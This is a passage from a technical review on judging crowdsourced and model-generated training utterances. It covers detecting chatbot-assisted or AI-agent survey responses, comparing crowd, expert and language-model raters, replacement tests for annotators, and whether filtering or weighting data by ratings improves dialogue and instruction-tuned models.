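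Estimates of how many survey responses come from AI agents, which fill in a survey with no person involved, conflict. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* covers 5,200 respondents from 10 platforms and puts automated responses at 11–16% on MTurk and at most 1% everywhere else. Even the MTurk ones looked more like old-fashioned scripts than language models. Prolific funded the study, and according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, a critic objects that outside researchers cannot try the company's detector. *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* reports that between 6% and 41% of participants failed its tests for AI, depending on the platform, compared with 2.4% of people tested in person. Careless people, who are probably more common online than in a supervised room, may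 account for some of the difference between the online and in-person rates.

Several familiar safeguards do little against chatbots:

- **Attention checks.** In *A Framework for Detecting AI Agents in Online Research*, ordinary checks detected 2.3% of AI agents.
- **Known answers.** The suspected cheats in the keystroke study outperformed other participants by up to 1.5 standard deviations. In Xu and Malkin's survey, however, only 67% of suspected chatbot users passed a comprehension question, compared with 91% of the others. They may have used a chatbot for the written answers and clicked carelessly through the rest.
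- **Minimum time.** Suspected chatbot users in the same survey took a median of 10 minutes, and the others took six, though the difference was not statistically significant. Yet when Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed researchers, 28 of the 44 who had seen chatbot use named unusually fast completion as a sign of it.
- **Approval rates.** Sehgal and colleagues found that researchers had approved 99.6% of the assisted submissions, including all 60 with a payment decision where the instructions clearly banned AI. A worker's approval rate therefore reveals almost nothing about chatbot use.
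- **Agreement.** People who submit the same chatbot's scores will agree with one another, so a filter based on agreement may keep them and remove an honest dissenter.

Questions that are easy for people but hard for current models work better. In the study of AI agents, six such "cognitive traps" detected 97.1% of agents but also flagged 4.1% of people. If 1% of 1,000 raters are agents, the traps will flag about 10 agents and 41 people. If 16% are agents, they will flag about 155 agents and 34 people. Failing the traps is therefore a good reason to remove a rater on MTurk, but on a platform with few agents it should only prompt a closer look.

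Records of copying can identify raters who consult a chatbot. Raters click on a score and have nothing to paste, so the useful evidence is whether they copied the item's text. *Whose Assessment of Distress?* flagged people who did this, but the method misses raters who take a screenshot instead.

Blocking copy and paste is less useful. When Xu and Malkin blocked it on MTurk, they still suspected at least 27% of participants of using a chatbot, and 29% gave useless answers such as "traffic jam" to a question about data policy. Asking people not to use AI may help. None of the 50 Prolific participants who were asked this were suspected of using it, compared with four of the 50 who were not asked, but a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

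Looking at a worker's record across many tasks is more promising, because a few people account for most chatbot use. In Sehgal and colleagues' data, 5% of the workers made 64% of the chatbot-assisted submissions. Without those 21 people, the rate of assisted submissions would have been 0.4% instead of 1%. A cap on items per worker would limit their influence even if nobody identified them.

*Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a statistical test for ratings that doesn't require known correct answers. The developer has a language model rate the same items, then checks whether workers' scores are still related to one another after allowing for the model's scores. Among utterances that the model scored 4, careful raters should still tend to prefer the same ones. Someone who copied the model's scores will have given all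 of these utterances a 4, so their scores will be unrelated to the other raters' preferences. But an honest rater with unusual tastes may also show little relation to the others, so a low test result is a reason to review that person's work rather than delete it automatically.

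## Should experts or language models rate instead of the crowd?

Even attentive crowd workers may not know what a developer needs. Mitchell and colleagues tested this on the paraphrases for their direction-giving robot. After the crowd had judged the paraphrases, one of the robot's developers decided which could go into the system unchanged.

For about 90% of the paraphrases, most of the five workers said that the meaning matched the original and that the paraphrase made sense in the dialogue, but the developer accepted only 487 of 1,493 different phrasings (33%).

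The developer most often rejected phrasings because they had bad grammar, were too long or too short, did not match the robot's style, or had incorrect punctuation. The developer rejected others for being too casual, presumptuous, impolite or general. Some did not fit the state of the dialogue or the way the software assembles the robot's turns, which no crowd worker could have known.

The workers and the developer answered different questions, so these figures do not show that the workers were unreliable. One worker rewrote "Okay, I think I can help you with that" as "I can help you ok". The meaning is the same, but a developer would have good reason to leave the rewrite out. A question that 90% of the phrasings pass also cannot pick out the best third, however carefully people answer it. Even if every phrasing the developer accepted had passed, only about 37% of those that passed would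 have been acceptable (33 / 90).

Mitchell and colleagues also tried to predict the developer's decisions. Their first rule kept phrasings that turned up repeatedly in the sample. The second also required that most workers agreed on the meaning and that the phrasing scored above average for naturalness. Stricter versions of both rules kept a larger share of acceptable phrasings but lost more of the good ones. The developer accepted between 50% and 78% of phrasings that had turned up more than once, depending on how much of the dialogue the writers had seen. Across all phrasings, the range was 35% to 45%. (These rates exceed 33% presumably because a phrasing that turned up under several conditions counts in each.)

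The researchers concluded that the crowd could shorten the developer's list but not replace the developer. However, the project was meant to make the robot less repetitive, and the phrasings that several people think of add the least variety.

Rating the paraphrases also cost more than collecting them. Workers earned 3 cents for writing a paraphrase and 7 cents for judging one. At those rates, collecting all the paraphrases cost about $280, while having five people judge a quarter of them, with each paraphrase shown in two dialogues, cost about $1,600. A developer who has to read every phrasing anyway might do better to skip the crowd's ratings, at least for a set of 1,493.

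A single developer's decisions are an imperfect standard, though. Nobody knows how many of the 487 a second developer would have accepted. In Dow and colleagues' product-review experiment, even a professional copy editor and the expert often ranked the reviews differently.

### Experts, crowd workers and models on the same conversations

Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, compared experts, crowd workers and language models as raters. The study used 200 conversations in which one person describes a problem and another offers support, 50 from each of four datasets. Each dataset has its own questions, 21 across all four, with scales of three to seven points. Three experts on communication, all co-authors of the paper, answered every question independently. The crowd's scores were averages of ratings from up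 to 11 workers per conversation, although one dataset had only one worker for each. Three language models also answered the questions, and the main results use Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The researchers measured agreement with a quadratically weighted kappa and compared the model and the crowd with the experts' median score. Across the 21 questions, the median kappa was 0.58 between two experts, 0.60 between the model and the experts, and 0.33 between the crowd and the experts. (The paper's discussion gives 0.20 for the crowd, but the median of the values in its table is 0.33.) The next table shows eight of the questions.

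| Question about the reply | Two experts | Model and experts | Crowd and experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encourages the person to say more | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.43 |
| Explores the person's feelings | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| Gives practical advice | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.34 |
| Makes the person feel understood | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.20 |
| Expresses warmth or concern | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Dismisses the person's emotions | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
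| Is relevant | 0.49 | 0.23 | 0.56 |
| Is fluent | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.35 |

The model came closest to the experts on questions about visible behaviour, such as whether a reply asks questions or gives advice. It did badly on dismissiveness, where the experts agreed moderately well with one another. The crowd was closer to the experts than the model was on fluency and relevance, the two criteria most like those that developers use for collected utterances. With only 50 conversations per dataset, the difference in fluency could easily be due to chance. The kappas for fluency may also be low because nearly all the replies were fluent.

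The median of 0.60 slightly overstates the model's performance because it compares the model with the median of three experts, which contains less error than one expert's score. If a single expert's rating has a reliability of 0.58, a fourth expert of the same quality should reach roughly 0.66 against the median of the other three. The model was therefore close to an expert but a little worse. Its instructions also included three examples that experts had scored, which gave it some evidence of how strict the experts were.

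The crowd had less help, and its scores were too generous, averaging higher than the experts' on 18 of the 21 questions. Weighted kappa counts that generosity as disagreement, so the crowd may have ordered the replies better than its kappa of 0.33 suggests. Some workers also misread the replies. In one dataset, 48% of the conversations that the experts called dismissive had at least one worker who thought the same reply validated the person's emotions or showed understanding. No two experts disagreed in that way.

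Figures from Kumar and colleagues suggest that training crowd workers may narrow their gap with experts, although the paper concludes that neither training nor averaging scores closes it. Workers for one dataset, who had practised for up to an hour with feedback, had an average kappa of 0.53 with the experts. For the other three datasets the average was between 0.23 and 0.35, even though those scores were usually averaged across several workers. The trained workers also had different questions and a simpler three-point scale, so training may not explain the whole difference, but an hour of practice is cheap compared with hiring experts.

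Matching experts is also not always the right goal, because ordinary readers may be better judges when the aim is to please users rather than to meet a professional standard. On six questions in one dataset, the crowd's ratings agreed more closely with those of the people who had received the replies (median kappa 0.33) than the experts' ratings did (0.11). Kumar and colleagues warn that recipients and crowd workers may both have scored generously out of politeness, which would raise their kappa without deeper agreement.

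### Why repeatability is weak evidence

A language model can give the same utterance almost the same score every time, which people often fail to do. In *Can GPT replace human raters?*, Mangiaterra, Al-Azary and colleagues (2025) had three GPT models rate 687 English and Italian metaphors, such as "Sarcasm is a knife", for familiarity, comprehensibility and imageability (how easily a phrase brings a picture to mind). They ran each model in two separate sessions and compared the scores with existing human ratings.

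| Model and criterion | Correlation with its own second session | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, familiarity, Italian | 0.98 | 0.20 |
| GPT-4o, familiarity, Italian | 0.98 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4o, imageability, English | 0.97 | 0.37 |
| GPT-4o, comprehensibility, English | 0.99 | 0.79 |

The repeat correlations are nearly identical, while agreement with human ratings ranges from poor to strong. Much of the repeatability comes from the researchers setting the temperature, which controls how much chance affects a model's output, to zero. When they used the ordinary ChatGPT website, where users cannot change this setting, the correlations between sessions were between 0.66 and 0.91.

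A fixed rule gives repeatable scores even when they don't measure quality. For example, a program that scored restaurant descriptions by counting their letters would correlate perfectly with itself but be useless for judging naturalness. A developer also cannot run one model ten times and apply the Spearman-Brown formula as if ten people had rated the utterance, because the formula assumes that raters' errors are independent, and repeated runs mostly repeat the same error.

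Using several models helps only if they make different mistakes. In the empathy study, the median alpha among the three models was 0.60, slightly higher than the 0.55 among the experts. This agreement could mean the models judged well, or that they had learned similar tendencies from similar training text.

A stronger test is whether the ratings predict something besides other ratings, such as people's response times. People respond faster to familiar metaphors, and Mangiaterra and colleagues found that GPT-4o's familiarity scores predicted response times about as well as human scores did. GPT-3.5's scores were just as repeatable but did not predict response times.

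A model's scores can also be too uniform to be useful. In *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?*, Han, Shin and colleagues (2026) had five language models write one-sentence interpretations of remarks from interviews with mathematics teachers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored all the interpretations, and trained people scored 60 of them, three to each. Claude gave 59 of those 60 the top score for coherence, so its coherence scores could hardly have helped anyone choose among them.

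Yet of the judge's five measures, coherence best matched people's overall ranking of the five writing models, with a rank correlation of 0.67 based on each model's average score. Four of the five coherence averages were between 4.99 and 5 out of 5, so the order of those four models depended on tiny differences. The judge's combined score had a correlation of 0.60. With only five models to rank, neither correlation is statistically significant.

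In the biggest disagreements over single items, Claude sometimes scored well below people and sometimes well above them. When an interviewer told a teacher "Right, right, oh my god, that's a lot", one model interpreted this as astonishment. People gave that interpretation an average of 4.9 out of 5, but Claude gave it 2 for faithfulness because it added something "not explicitly stated". Another interpretation took "Mmm, for math teacher. Yeah, okay" to describe extensive teaching experience, and Claude gave it full marks while people gave it 2.2. The researchers recommend using language-model judges to eliminate weak models and having people compare the rest. Claude and the people did put the same two models at the bottom, though one of these often stopped mid-sentence, which is easy to spot.

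### Comparing a model with a spread of human scores

Researchers usually reduce the human scores for each item to a majority or median before comparing them with a model's. *Beyond Correlation* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2024) shows how this can make a model look better than it is. In one of its datasets, five people labelled each pair of sentences by whether one follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. The table compares the alpha among the human labels with the alpha between their majority label and Claude 3 Sonnet's label.

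| Items | Among people | Model and human majority |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| All five people agree (58% of items) | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Fewer than four agree (16% of items) | 0.04 | 0.37 |

The model seems as good as a person overall only because it does comparatively well on items where people disagree, as almost any rater would. When two people give different answers to a yes-or-no question, a third answer chosen at random must match one of them, so it cannot make the agreement worse. In simulations by Elangovan and colleagues, even a random labeller seemed to match people better than they matched one another when people disagreed on most items.

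The researchers recommend reporting results separately by how much people agreed. The 1.00 in the table is not a fair standard for the model, because they chose those items for their unanimous labels, and a sixth person would probably have differed on a few. Still, the model chose a different label on 11% of the items on which all five people agreed, and on 20% in a second dataset. A developer should read those disagreements first, because they are likely to reveal consistent mistakes by the model.

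For matters of taste, Elangovan and colleagues propose the binned Jensen-Shannon divergence, a measure that keeps all the human scores and is calculated in three steps.

1. Group the utterances by their median human score, so that all those with a median of 4 are in one group, or bin.
2. For each bin, work out what share of all the human scores were 1, 2, 3 and so on, and do the same for the model's scores.
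3. Calculate how far apart the two sets of shares are, and average the results over the bins, giving more weight to bins with more utterances.

If P is the human distribution in a bin, M is the model's and Q is the average of the two, the distance in step 3 is

JS = ½ Σ P(s) × log₂(P(s) / Q(s)) + ½ Σ M(s) × log₂(M(s) / Q(s))

where the sums run over the possible scores s, and a score that nobody gave adds nothing. The result is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no scores in common.

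Suppose three people rate each of 100 utterances. They give 60 of the utterances a 3, a 4 and a 5, and the other 40 three 4s, so every utterance has a median of 4. Overall, 20% of the human ratings are 3s, 60% are 4s and 20% are 5s. A model that gives every utterance a 4 matches every median, but JS is 0.24 because the model's scores don't vary as the human ratings do.

The measure has a serious weakness when used to select data. A model that assigned 3s, 4s and 5s at random in the right proportions would score 0 in this bin, even though its ratings would not help distinguish one utterance from another. Elangovan and colleagues acknowledge that the measure can hide errors on individual items, and recommend using it alongside separate results for items on which people agree.

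Plotting the score distributions can be as useful as calculating agreement. When Mistral Large scored summaries for coherence from 1 to 5, its alpha with the median human score was 0.49. A chart showed that the model never gave a 1 and hardly ever gave a 5, whereas the median human score was 5 for 24% of the summaries. Keeping only the summaries that the model scored 5 would have left almost none.

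### When may a model replace a rater?

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed a test that, unlike these measures, gives a cut-off for using a model. It leaves out one human annotator at a time and counts how often the model's score is at least as close to the remaining annotators' scores as the left-out annotator's score is. The test allows the model to do slightly worse than the person because the model costs less. The model passes if it meets this standard, with statistical significance, for at least half of the annotators. The test needs at least three annotators and 50 to 100 items.

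That version is awkward for crowdsourcing, because it compares the model with each person over many items and crowd workers may rate only a few. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, therefore designed one that does not need to know who gave which score. It draws a random sample of items, picks three human scores for each, and calculates Krippendorff's alpha. It then replaces one of the three scores with the model's and calculates alpha again. After many repetitions, the model passes if alpha falls by less than a set margin in at least 95% of them. The margin is

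margin = 0.1 × (1 − alpha among people)

One of the 20 datasets, 10k-Prompts, resembles the data in a collection project. It contains prompts written by people and by models, which human annotators rated for quality from 1 to 5. Alpha among the annotators was 0.37 and the margin is 0.063, so a model whose score replaces one human score must reliably keep alpha above about 0.31. After the replacement, alpha averaged 0.43 for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, 0.40 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.35 for both versions of GPT-5.6.

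These figures allow a rough estimate of what a model's rating is worth. A panel of three has three pairs of raters, and replacing one person changes two of them, so

alpha with the model ≈ (alpha among people + 2 × agreement between model and person) / 3

Flash-Lite's ratings agree with a person's at 0.46, while two people's ratings agree with each other at 0.37. The average of two people's ratings would agree with a third person's at about 0.45, so one Flash-Lite rating is about as good as the average of two human ratings. A GPT-5.6 rating, at 0.34, is slightly worse than a single human rating. Flash-Lite was the best of 11 models on this dataset, so luck may have raised its figure a little.

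A model that passes the test can therefore stand in for one typical annotator, but it may still be a poor replacement for a whole panel. The average of five people would agree with another person at about 0.53, better than any of these models. Where five people now rate each utterance, a developer could reasonably replace two of them with Flash-Lite, but replacing all five would make the scores less reliable.

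Whether a model passes depends heavily on the task. With instructions to reason step by step, the 18 models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset (35%). Every model tested on restaurant reviews passed, while none passed on persuasiveness. With the best of up to five prompting methods, the total rose to 95 (47%), and Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of the 20 datasets. Trying several methods on the same items gives a model more chances to pass by luck, so a developer should choose the prompt using one set of items and run the test on another.

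The test worked well on the one dataset with known correct answers, a collection of small photographs. Of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people, eight passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did.

The test cannot detect mistakes that the model shares with the people. It also becomes too easy to pass when people hardly agree, because the margin grows. In simulations, random scores began to pass when alpha among people was below 0.1, and Omar and colleagues advise using the test only when alpha is at least 0.2. A model can also pass when compared with the whole group but fail when compared with part of it. Four models passed on a dataset of conversations rated for safety, but three of them failed when the test used only the ratings by Latinx annotators.

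The test is cheap because about 100 items are often enough. Müller and colleagues paid 42p per evaluation for whole film dialogues. At that rate, three ratings for each of 100 items would cost £126.

### Sending only the uncertain items to people

A developer can also have a model rate every item and ask people to rate only those it is least confident about. *Double Triangle Annotation* (2026), which concerns historical documents, describes this as the main way to combine models and people, and cites savings of 50% to 96% that a team led by Wang reported in 2021. For example, if a model is confident about 8,000 of 10,000 utterances and five people rate each of the remaining 2,000, the project needs 10,000 human ratings instead of 50,000.

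*HyPAC* (2026) adds a middle step, sending each item to a fast, cheap model, a slower model that reasons before answering, or a person. It aims to minimize cost while keeping the overall error rate below a limit the developer sets. It counts any difference from the human label as an error, mostly treating that label as the truth. That works for judging whether an utterance matches its meaning representation (MR), but three people may give three different scores for naturalness, so a guarantee of matching one of them is much less useful.

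The savings also depend on the model having low confidence in its wrong ratings. If it accepts "expensive" for "cheap" with high confidence, no person will check the utterance. To test for this, a developer can have people rate a random sample of the items the model rated with high confidence. If they find no errors in 300, the true error rate among those items is probably below 1%.

As with automatic filtering, removing the obvious cases will probably lower agreement among the people who rate the remaining utterances, so each of those utterances will need more ratings.

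These raters should also not see the model's score before giving their own. *Double Triangle Annotation* reviews research in which annotators who saw a model's labels were more confident but no faster, and tended to defer to the model. The paper's own method shows people two conflicting answers instead of one suggestion, but for a rating on a scale, it is simpler to hide the model's score.

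## Does selecting data by human rating produce better models?

Better training data can produce much better models, but most of the evidence comes from data that software scored or repaired. The evidence for selecting data by human rating is weaker.

A developer can use ratings in training in four ways:

- Cut-off: discard every utterance whose average score falls below a set value.
- Weighting: keep everything, but let utterances with higher scores count for more.
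- Repair: correct the utterances with low scores, or correct their meaning representations (MRs).
- Extra training signal: train the model to predict the ratings as well as to write the text.

Weighting works through the loss, a number that measures how badly a model predicts the training text and that training tries to reduce. If each utterance has a weight w, then

weighted loss = Σ (w × loss on the utterance) / Σ w

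On a six-point scale, the weight w could be (score − 1) / 5, which gives a 6 a weight of 1, a 4 a weight of 0.6 and a 1 a weight of 0. A cut-off is a special case where every weight is 0 or 1. Weighting treats average scores of 3.9 and 4.1 almost alike, which makes sense when the difference could easily be due to chance.

An extra training signal adds a second loss:

total loss = loss on the text + loss on the predicted ratings

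To reduce the second part, the model has to learn to tell highly rated lines from poorly rated ones, which may also improve what it writes.

### What a cut-off discards

Suppose that 200 of 1,000 utterances are bad, and a developer discards the 200 with the lowest average ratings. If a single rating has a reliability of 0.30, and quality and rating errors are normally distributed, the results are roughly these:

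| Ratings per utterance | Bad ones discarded | Good ones discarded | Bad ones kept | Bad share of the 800 kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (random choice) | 40 | 160 | 160 | 20% |
| 1 | 93 | 107 | 107 | 13% |
| 3 | 121 | 79 | 79 | 10% |
| 10 | 150 | 50 | 50 | 6% |

When each utterance has three ratings, the cut-off halves the share of bad utterances, but 79 of the 200 it discards are good. Most of those 79 are close to the boundary, so losing them matters less than losing 79 clearly good utterances would.

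With three ratings, the developer discards 79 good utterances to remove 121 bad ones. This improves the model if a bad utterance harms it at least two thirds as much as a good one helps it. If bad utterances also help the model, but less than good ones, discarding them makes it worse.

A cut-off used in practice can also be more lenient than it sounds. For *POQue*, Vallurupalli, Ghosh and colleagues (2022) paid crowd workers to read short stories and news passages and describe how events turned out for one of the people involved. Three other workers then rated a random sample of 1,545 of the 7,772 annotations on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The researchers kept an annotation for their curated set if it averaged at least 3.0 in each of four rating tasks, and 1,196 (77%) qualified.

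A 3 on this scale means "neutral", so an annotation could pass a task even if two of the three raters somewhat disagreed that it was valid, as long as the third strongly agreed (2 + 2 + 5 = 9, an average of 3.0). But requiring a pass on four tasks makes good annotations more likely to be rejected. If each task wrongly failed 5% of good annotations, independently of the others, 19% would fail at least one.

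*POQue* used the 1,196 accepted annotations as its test set and put the 349 rejected ones in its training data, along with more than 6,000 that nobody had rated. If the unrated annotations would have failed at the same rate, about 1,400 of them were as poor as the rejected ones, so removing only the 349 would have left most of the poor annotations in the training data. Using the ratings for the test set was sensible because an error there distorts every later comparison between models. *POQue* is therefore an example of using human ratings to improve testing rather than training.

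### The E2E dataset

In the E2E restaurant project, the pilot's ratings led the researchers to collect a fifth of the roughly 50,000 texts using pictures, but ratings did not determine which texts they kept. Novikova, Dušek and Rieser (2017), in *Data-driven Natural Language Generation*, cited the pilot's ratings as evidence that crowdsourcing could supply good enough training data. The published accounts of the full dataset describe automatic checks but no rating of each text.

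The ratings can only have had a small effect on average quality. In the pilot, pictures raised naturalness by 0.34 points. If they had the same effect in the full dataset, using them for a fifth of the texts raised its average naturalness by about 0.07 points.

The larger problem was that many texts did not match their MRs. *The E2E Dataset* presented this as a useful feature because workers could skip details they considered unimportant, so a system trained on the data would have to learn which content to express. *Findings of the E2E NLG Challenge* (Dušek, Novikova and Rieser, 2018) later treated the same mismatches as noise that systems must cope with. Most systems in the challenge handled this noise poorly and produced texts with similar errors.

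Dušek and colleagues measured the damage in 2019 with the script that had corrected the coffee shop Cotto's MR. They used the slot error rate, where a slot is an attribute such as the price range:

slot error rate = (added + missing + wrong attributes) / attributes in the MR

The slot error rate in the original training data was 17.7%. The researchers corrected the MRs to fit the texts, then trained two systems on each version of the data. One system, TGen, normally writes several candidate texts and uses a second model (a reranker) to choose the one that best matches the MR. They also tested TGen without a reranker and with the script as the reranker. The table gives the slot error rates in the systems' output for the original test set, averaged over five training runs.

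| System | Original training data | Corrected training data |
|---|---|---|
| TGen without a reranker | 15.94% | 0.97% |
| TGen with its usual reranker | 4.27% | 0.12% |
| TGen with the script as reranker | 1.80% | 0.03% |
| SC-LSTM | 31.51% | 29.37% |

TGen made far fewer errors when trained on corrected data, even though the corrected training set had 20% fewer texts because the researchers removed those that overlapped with the test set. Its error rate was 0.97%, compared with 4.27% when the usual reranker was added instead. SC-LSTM hardly improved and did badly on both versions of the data, so something other than noisy data was limiting its performance.

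The same script corrected the training data and counted the errors, which could bias the results, but a manual check supports them. In 100 texts from TGen with its usual reranker, people found 22 missing attributes after training on the original data and none after training on the corrected data. The number of slightly clumsy texts also fell from 14 to 5. The script made only two mistakes across 400 outputs.

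Dušek and colleagues also tried correcting one type of error at a time. The 100 outputs had one missing attribute when they fixed only the MRs whose texts left information out, and 23 when they fixed only the MRs whose texts added information. Nearly all the benefit came from no longer training TGen on texts that left something out. Some of the benefit may have come from variety, since the corrected training set had 72% more distinct MRs than the original.

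Repair had the advantage here of keeping texts that a cut-off would have discarded. If about 40% of the training texts had some mismatch, as in the researchers' small sample, a cut-off would have removed around 17,000 texts, many of them in good English. But the success came from the script, and the pilot's rating questions would have been a poor substitute because none of them covered whether a text matched its MR.

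Results from the challenge also suggest that selecting data for a single quality can make a system worse. One team entered two versions of its system, Slug, the second trained only on complex sentences from the dataset. In the human evaluation that Dušek and colleagues reported in 2018, the original version came first of 21 systems for quality and second or third for naturalness. The second version came between fifth and seventh for quality and between 13th and 17th for naturalness. It also had less training data, which may explain part of the drop.

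### Does it help to discard low-scoring dialogues?

Shuster, Urbanek and colleagues (2020), in *Deploying Lifelong Open-Domain Dialogue Learning*, tested whether poor data is worth keeping. They collected 41,131 training dialogues from LIGHT, a fantasy role-playing game in which people chat in character with a model. A model also scored each player's lines by ranking each one against a large set of alternative replies, awarding one to four stars according to the rank, and adding up the stars. A complete dialogue had six player lines, so its lowest possible score was 6.

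The researchers trained models to pick a player's real next line from 20 candidates. Training on all the data gave the highest accuracy, 87.06%. Removing dialogues that scored below 6, which were unfinished and made up 4% of the total, reduced accuracy to 86.69%. Removing all dialogues that scored below 9 reduced it to 85.38%.

The first drop is small and the paper gives no margin of error, so it could be chance. The second is more striking because accuracy fell even though the stricter cut-off made the training data more like the validation data. The researchers had used the same score to choose the validation dialogues, all of which scored at least 9.

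In another experiment, Shuster and colleagues added 10,000 examples from a single score band to the existing 111,000 crowd-written utterances, and did this separately for each band. Models performed better as the score of the added examples rose. The validation set favoured high-scoring data, but a smaller gain also appeared on crowd-written dialogues that had not been selected by score. Accuracy on these dialogues was 86.59% when the added examples came from dialogues that scored 6 and 87.11% when they came from dialogues that scored 16.

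These results are compatible, because high-scoring examples improved the model more than low-scoring ones, but the low-scoring ones still helped. A developer who already has the data and can train on all of it should hesitate to discard any, while one who can train on only 10,000 examples should choose those with the highest scores. The removal test also doesn't show that the scores were useless, because removing the same number of dialogues at random might have harmed the model more.

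Other research found that training on filtered data can work better than training on all of it. *Identifying Untrustworthy Samples* (Shen, Zhan and colleagues, 2021) automatically scored dialogue on seven qualities, including fluency, repetition and whether a reply fits what came before. It used a search procedure to weight the qualities in a way that improved the trained model, then removed the lowest-scoring 26% of a collection of film subtitles and 12% of DailyDialog, a set of human-written everyday conversations.

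For each of four types of model, three people compared replies to 100 test prompts from versions trained on the full data and on the filtered data. The models trained on the filtered data won 43% to 56% of the comparisons and lost 7% to 15%, with the rest tied. This is good evidence that some dialogue data does more harm than good. But the raters judged the finished models and had no part in choosing the data.

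*Stop Filtering* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2022) used the same two sources but filtered by one automatic score at a time. The scores measured consistency (whether a reply fits the prompt), entropy (used to remove generic lines) and specificity (how rare the words are). The table shows the results on DailyDialog. BLEU measures how much the model's replies share words and phrases with human-written ones, and the last column is the number of different words as a share of all words in the replies.

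| Score used for filtering | Data kept | BLEU | Different words |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0.292 | 2.16% |
| Consistency | 80% | 0.330 | 2.25% |
| Consistency | 50% | 0.314 | 0.88% |
| Entropy | 80% | 0.307 | 1.66% |
| Entropy | 50% | 0.315 | 0.96% |
| Specificity | 80% | 0.244 | 1.32% |
| Specificity | 50% | 0.199 | 0.61% |

Only a mild filter for consistency improved both measures. Filtering for specificity made both worse, and keeping half the data made the replies much more repetitive, whichever score the researchers used to select it. Part of the added repetition may come from having less data, and comparing these models with one trained on a random half would show how much.

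Li and colleagues argue that examples that score low on one quality are often good in another way, so filtering on one score removes useful material. Shen and colleagues combined seven qualities and removed less data, which may explain their better results. The source of the data probably matters too, since both teams found larger improvements in automatic measures on the film subtitles than on DailyDialog, which had fewer bad examples to begin with. Utterances that crowd workers wrote to order and that passed automatic filtering are more like DailyDialog, so filtering them by human rating will probably produce the smaller gain.

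Weighting the data was no safer than filtering it. When Li and colleagues weighted DailyDialog by consistency, BLEU rose to 0.343, but the share of distinct words fell sharply to 0.50%.

They instead trained the model on all the data first, then added small sets of new parameters, called adapters, and adjusted only these on the highest-scoring half of the data for each quality. BLEU on DailyDialog rose to between 0.38 and 0.39, and the share of distinct words doubled to over 4%. People also preferred the resulting responses to those from models trained on filtered data. A developer could do the same with human ratings. This would limit the harm from a noisy cut-off, because the model would already have learned from the good utterances that the cut-off rejects.

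### Human ratings as an extra training signal

Nyberg, Manuvinakurike and Paetzel-Prüsmann (2021) used human ratings in training in *Estimating Subjective Crowd-Evaluations as an Additional Objective to Improve Natural Language Generation*. Crowd workers had written 1,512 lines for a robot that plays a geography game with a person. Five other workers rated each line for how typical and how offensive it was, and for its emotional tone, from −4 (extremely frustrated) to +4 (extremely excited). The researchers trained some models only to write lines and others to both write lines and predict the average tone rating.

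Raters then judged new lines from each type of model. The models with the extra task scored 3.27 for typicality, compared with 2.76 and 2.87 for the two types without it. Their lines were also less offensive and did more to move the conversation forward.

It is too early to credit the ratings, because the same models had a second extra task, which was to tell the real line for a situation from a random one. Nyberg and colleagues believe that predicting tone contributed more, because the models took longer to learn it. This is weak evidence, since a task that is easy to learn can also be helpful.

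The advantage in typicality also depended on earlier training. Half the models had first been trained on about 25,000 conversations from another dataset, and the extra tasks made lines more typical only for these models. Models trained only on the game's lines performed about equally well with or without the tasks. During the earlier training, the first extra task was to predict emotion labels that came with the other dataset, not crowd ratings, so the benefit may have come largely from those labels or from the second task.

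Nyberg and colleagues kept lines in the training data that raters had rejected as too offensive or not typical enough of the original robot, because even these could show the model what the situation was about. All six models wrote lines more offensive than the human-written ones. The researchers suggest that removing the rejected lines might help, but note that such models can also pick up offensive language from their original internet training. Training the same model with and without the rejected lines would help separate the two causes.

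### Instruction and preference data

Instruction tuning trains a general language model on instructions paired with answers. The best-known result there in favour of human selection is LIMA (2023). *How Instruction and Reasoning Data shape Post-Training* (2025) reports that LIMA showed as few as 1,000 high-quality examples curated by people could substantially improve how well a model follows instructions. This suggests that careful curation can replace a great deal of data. The result is less informative about crowd ratings, because a few people assembling a collection can also make sure it is varied, while an average score for each item doesn't measure variety.

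Much of the later work replaces human judgement with automatic scores. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) scores each example by how much it helps a model with other difficult tasks when included in the prompt. Models trained on the selected 10% of the data beat models trained on all of it in nearly every evaluation. Some instruction datasets evidently contain a lot of redundant or harmful material.

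A random 10% of the data might also have beaten the full dataset, so beating it does not prove that the scores identified the best examples. *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* (2025) compared selection methods with random selection, choosing up to 2.5 million examples from as many as 5.8 million. Many recently proposed methods did worse than random selection, and some got worse when they had more data to choose from. A fairly simple method, which selects examples using a language model's internal representation of the text, did consistently better than more complex ones.

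Including random examples can even help. *Train on Validation (ToV)* (2025) compared training sets of only top-scoring examples with sets that were half top-scoring and half random. The mixed sets did better in three of five instruction-tuning experiments. The paper suggests that a set of only top-scoring examples may be less diverse, and that it differs from the random data on which the scores were based. The first reason would also apply to human ratings. If raters all like the same kind of restaurant description, the highest-rated examples may all be of that kind.

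A fair comparison also has to control for length. In *"High-Quality" Data for Early-Stage Instruction Tuning*, Necula, Gvadzabia and Serrano (2026) divided instruction data into low, middle and high groups on each of several automatic measures. They gave the groups roughly equal amounts of text, not equal numbers of examples, and trained a model on each. The response ratio, which reflects how much of an example is the answer, best predicted whether the example was useful. People may rate longer answers higher, so a model trained on the top-rated answers could improve only because it had more answer text to learn from.

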